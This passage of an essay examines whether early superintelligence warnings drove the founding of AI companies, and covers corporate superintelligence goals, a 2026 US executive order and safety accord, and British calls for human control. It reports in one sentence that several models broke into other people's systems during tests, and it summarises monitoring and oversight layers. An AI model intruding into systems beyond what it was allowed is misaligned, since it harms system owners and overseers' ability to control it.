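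But Yudkowsky could have foreseen the misreading, because MIRI itself had planned for a small group to build AI when the world would not do it safely. If he had argued publicly ten years earlier that nobody should start such a company, he would have been harder to misread, but he could hardly have made that argument while he still hoped to build a friendly AI himself.

If Yudkowsky and Soares's account is right, Altman and Musk cannot claim a misunderstanding, because they had heard the objection from the people who made the warning before they went ahead. They are mostly responsible for that decision.

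### Pacing and a resignation

In 2015 Altman thought stopping AI development was almost impossible. In September 2026 he and Musk supported Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule aimed at the early stages of an intelligence explosion. He still opposes a general pause. In July Musk made a more modest proposal to give rival companies a week or two to examine each new model before its release.

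These proposals challenge the argument for building first, which assumed that someone else would build AGI whatever careful people did. If companies and governments can agree to slow down, that was never certain, and the founders could have tried harder to get an agreement when there were fewer companies to persuade. An agreement between two companies requires trust between only one pair, while an agreement among five requires it between ten.

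Amodei can reasonably reply that a company at the frontier can offer to hold back its own models if others do the same, while a campaigner has no models to hold back. Governments may also take AI more seriously now that they can see what it does. He was already hoping for cooperation in 2017, so it would be unfair to accuse him of taking up the idea only once Anthropic was rich. Whether his place at the frontier was worth the extra competition depends on whether he gets an agreement, and by December 2026 he had only voluntary commitments.

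Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, had lost patience with this strategy by September. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he said that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible AI company. His time at Anthropic was apparently short, and the company delayed training its next model by six weeks, which doesn't look like an all-out race. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to fall far behind by slowing down alone.

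Coxon's departure put AI safety in the spotlight, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). It probably did little to slow Anthropic directly, because the company can hire someone else to do his work. People usually give the same reason for not resigning, and it resembles the argument for building first, which is that someone else will build the technology anyway.

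## How superintelligence became a declared goal of companies and governments

OpenAI's founders gave the danger of superhuman AI as a reason for starting the company, but in their 2018 charter they named AGI as their goal. At the time, "superintelligence" was mainly Bostrom's word for something that might end humanity. By the end of 2025, four companies had announced that they were trying to build superintelligence, and in 2026 an American president made the word his government's term for all AI.

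### OpenAI changes its goal

OpenAI wrote at length about danger in its first official statements on superintelligence, in 2023. The plan it published that February, which also explained why a short timeline might be safer, warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and that so could "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead". The second warning is close to Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, even in its wording. OpenAI thanked Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, for reading a draft of the plan.

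In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency to inspect the largest AI projects, like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They wrote that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because more and more groups were working on it. In July, OpenAI said superintelligence could lead to human extinction and gave a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike four years to work out how to control it.

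The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both its leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He promised faster scientific discovery and great prosperity, and mentioned a need for care without saying what might go wrong. That June he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" and proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Yudkowsky had also long asked for safety to come first, but he meant that developers should wait to build superintelligence until the safety problem was solved.

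### Three more companies

Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy on 19 June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The company's founding statement promised "one goal and one product", with no distraction from other products or short-term commercial pressure. The founders called safety the most important technical problem of our time, but did not describe what an unsafe superintelligence would do. They planned to improve the technology "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but did not explain how they would tell whether safety was ahead.

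A year later Gross left for Meta, which was recruiting top researchers for its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"* reports that other companies, probably including Meta, had shown interest in Safe Superintelligence itself. Sutskever told staff and investors that the company would stay independent.

In a letter of 30 July 2025 titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knew them deeply and helped them reach their goals, have adventures and be a better friend. People would probably use it through glasses that pick up what their owners see and hear.

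Zuckerberg discussed the danger in only two sentences, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about them and careful about which models it released for anyone to download. He was more worried about rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. His plan is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's singleton, because he wanted to distribute power instead of concentrating it. But like OpenAI's original plan to spread AI widely, it assumes that a superintelligence will do what its owner wants.

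Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since cast doubt on that assumption. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, or of AI that improves itself without limits. He urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

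Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who by then ran its consumer AI business. He promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, with uses including medical diagnosis and clean energy. He was franker about the danger than Zuckerberg, asking how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers and saying he had met nobody with a reassuring answer. He proposed limiting how much the systems could do by themselves and building some of them for particular fields.

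A machine that surpasses doctors only at diagnosis is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman's version may well be safer because it is narrower, but it also shows how loosely companies could use the word. The timing also had an ordinary business explanation, since a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft the month before to pursue AGI on its own.

### The American order and accord

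On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order keeps the existing legal definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, so it includes spam filters. Trump also asked his science adviser for a draft law with a new definition within 60 days.

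The official reason was pride in the technology. In the passages Giella quotes, the White House praises American innovators, says today's systems far exceed what people once imagined, and looks forward to "limitless opportunities". There may also have been a political reason. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development". If that is right, officials chose the word that risk writers use for the most dangerous kind of AI because it sounded better than "artificial". Trump said in December that the technology was "not artificial, it's super", but added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

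Others kept to something like the older meaning. California congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the new term only for a model that had reached, or was close to reaching, "the high bar of super intelligence". In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he presumably did not mean all AI.

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of safeguards:

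1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and in use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

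Under the accord, companies should also keep their models from breaking into other people's systems, as several models had recently done during tests. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of laws later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

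Alignment, which had been the concern of a small institute twenty years earlier, was now part of an agreement signed by a president. The agreement did not adopt the institute's conclusion. The signatories agreed to check their models while they continued building them, and none promised to stop before reaching superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### The British call for control

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, held a similar belief in AI's power but favoured a more cautious policy. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain would seek during its 2027 G20 presidency.

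Burnham relied on a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. He read out a passage saying that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute called it highly uncertain whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without human involvement. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

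This is Good's intelligence explosion, treated as a practical problem for a government. Zuckerberg had cited the same process, AI that improves itself, as a reason to expect superintelligence soon and welcome it, while Burnham cited it as a reason for restraint. The American administration rejected the kind of remedy Burnham wanted. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the United Nations Security Council a week before Trump's order that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation.

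Britain has less to lose from restraint than the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Burnham may still be right about the danger, but his position is easier to take in a country that is unlikely to build superintelligence first.

### Whether officials cite the warnings

None of the government statements quoted here names Bostrom or Yudkowsky, though one might expect some to if the warnings had persuaded governments to race. Among the companies' texts, OpenAI's February 2023 plan has the closest link to the warnings, since it mentions a "decisive superintelligence lead" and thanks Soares. But OpenAI was more than seven years old by then, so the plan cannot explain why anyone founded the company.

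The clearest official call for a race is from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Hassabis had used the same comparison for DeepMind in 2012, and Altman had used it for OpenAI in 2015. But American politicians have proposed Manhattan Projects for many goals, from energy to cancer, so the shared comparison is weak evidence that the commission got the idea from the founders.

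Rendall and colleagues cite writers, not officials, for the claim that the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. They include Bostrom and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superintelligence safety team and who argued in June 2024 that the free world must win. Aschenbrenner's essays came out five months before the commission's report and attracted attention in Washington. He is a plausible link between the writers and the officials, though the dates alone can't show that the commissioners got the idea from him.

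Trump clearly believes that there is a race and that it matters. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an Inside the Suits page that tracks the order, records that he told a television interviewer he didn't mind guardrails unless they left the country "in a deep second position". Someone can want to be first for jobs, weapons or prestige without expecting the winner to control the world. Belief in a race has also spread even though Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

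### What the spread of a word can prove

How often people use the word "superintelligence" is a poor measure of what they believe. According to Inside the Suits, the government's AI website used "AI" 45 times on 2 October 2026 and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". Officials were following an order and need not have changed their minds about what the machines could do.

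Changes in how people spend money are better evidence. Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had played down worries about AGI, but by the end of 2025 both ran companies with superintelligence teams, and Zuckerberg had reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join his. Belief in very powerful AI had evidently spread to people who once thought it far-fetched or not worth discussing.

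Showing that the warnings caused the spending is much harder. Zuckerberg had heard them for more than ten years before he set up the laboratory. By then ChatGPT had shown that people wanted the product, and Meta had plenty of money to invest, having taken in $47.52 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site. Working products and paying customers gave companies enough reason to spend. Amazon, which had not declared superintelligence its goal, planned to spend more than $100 billion that year on data centres and other equipment, mostly for AI.

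Safe Superintelligence is the exception, because it had no product and no customers. Investors had still put $2 billion into its latest round by the summer of 2025. They were paying for the prospect of superintelligence, or for Sutskever, whose record went back to AlexNet. If the old arguments about a decisive prize still persuaded people to invest after ChatGPT, Safe Superintelligence is one of the most likely examples.

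A company's use of the word "superintelligence" for its goal is weak evidence that warnings led it to invest, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that warnings caused the company's decision, or odds of 1 to 4. If they did, the company might have a 90 per cent chance of calling its goal superintelligence. If it only wanted to keep up with its rivals, the chance might be 80 per cent, because the word was fashionable and helped with recruitment. Learning that the company used the word multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the historian's estimate to only about 22 per cent.

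An internal memo written before the decision that used Bostrom's argument to recommend the investment would be much stronger evidence that the warnings mattered. Suppose the chance of finding such a memo is 30 per cent if they mattered and 1 per cent if they did not. Finding one would multiply the odds that they mattered by 30, raising the probability to about 88 per cent. Finding none would lower the probability only to about 15 per cent, because people often leave no record of what persuaded them. The lack of citations in official texts is even weaker evidence, since governments seldom credit philosophers in public.

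The most useful documents would be the notes of Safe Superintelligence's investors, Meta's board papers from the spring of 2025, and the drafts behind the commission's recommendation. A historian would want to know what each decision-maker believed before reading the argument, and whether the argument changed how much they were willing to spend. The files of investors who read the same argument and declined to invest would help just as much. Musk's lawsuit made public some of the private emails about OpenAI's founding, but no comparable set of documents is public for the decisions of 2024 to 2026.
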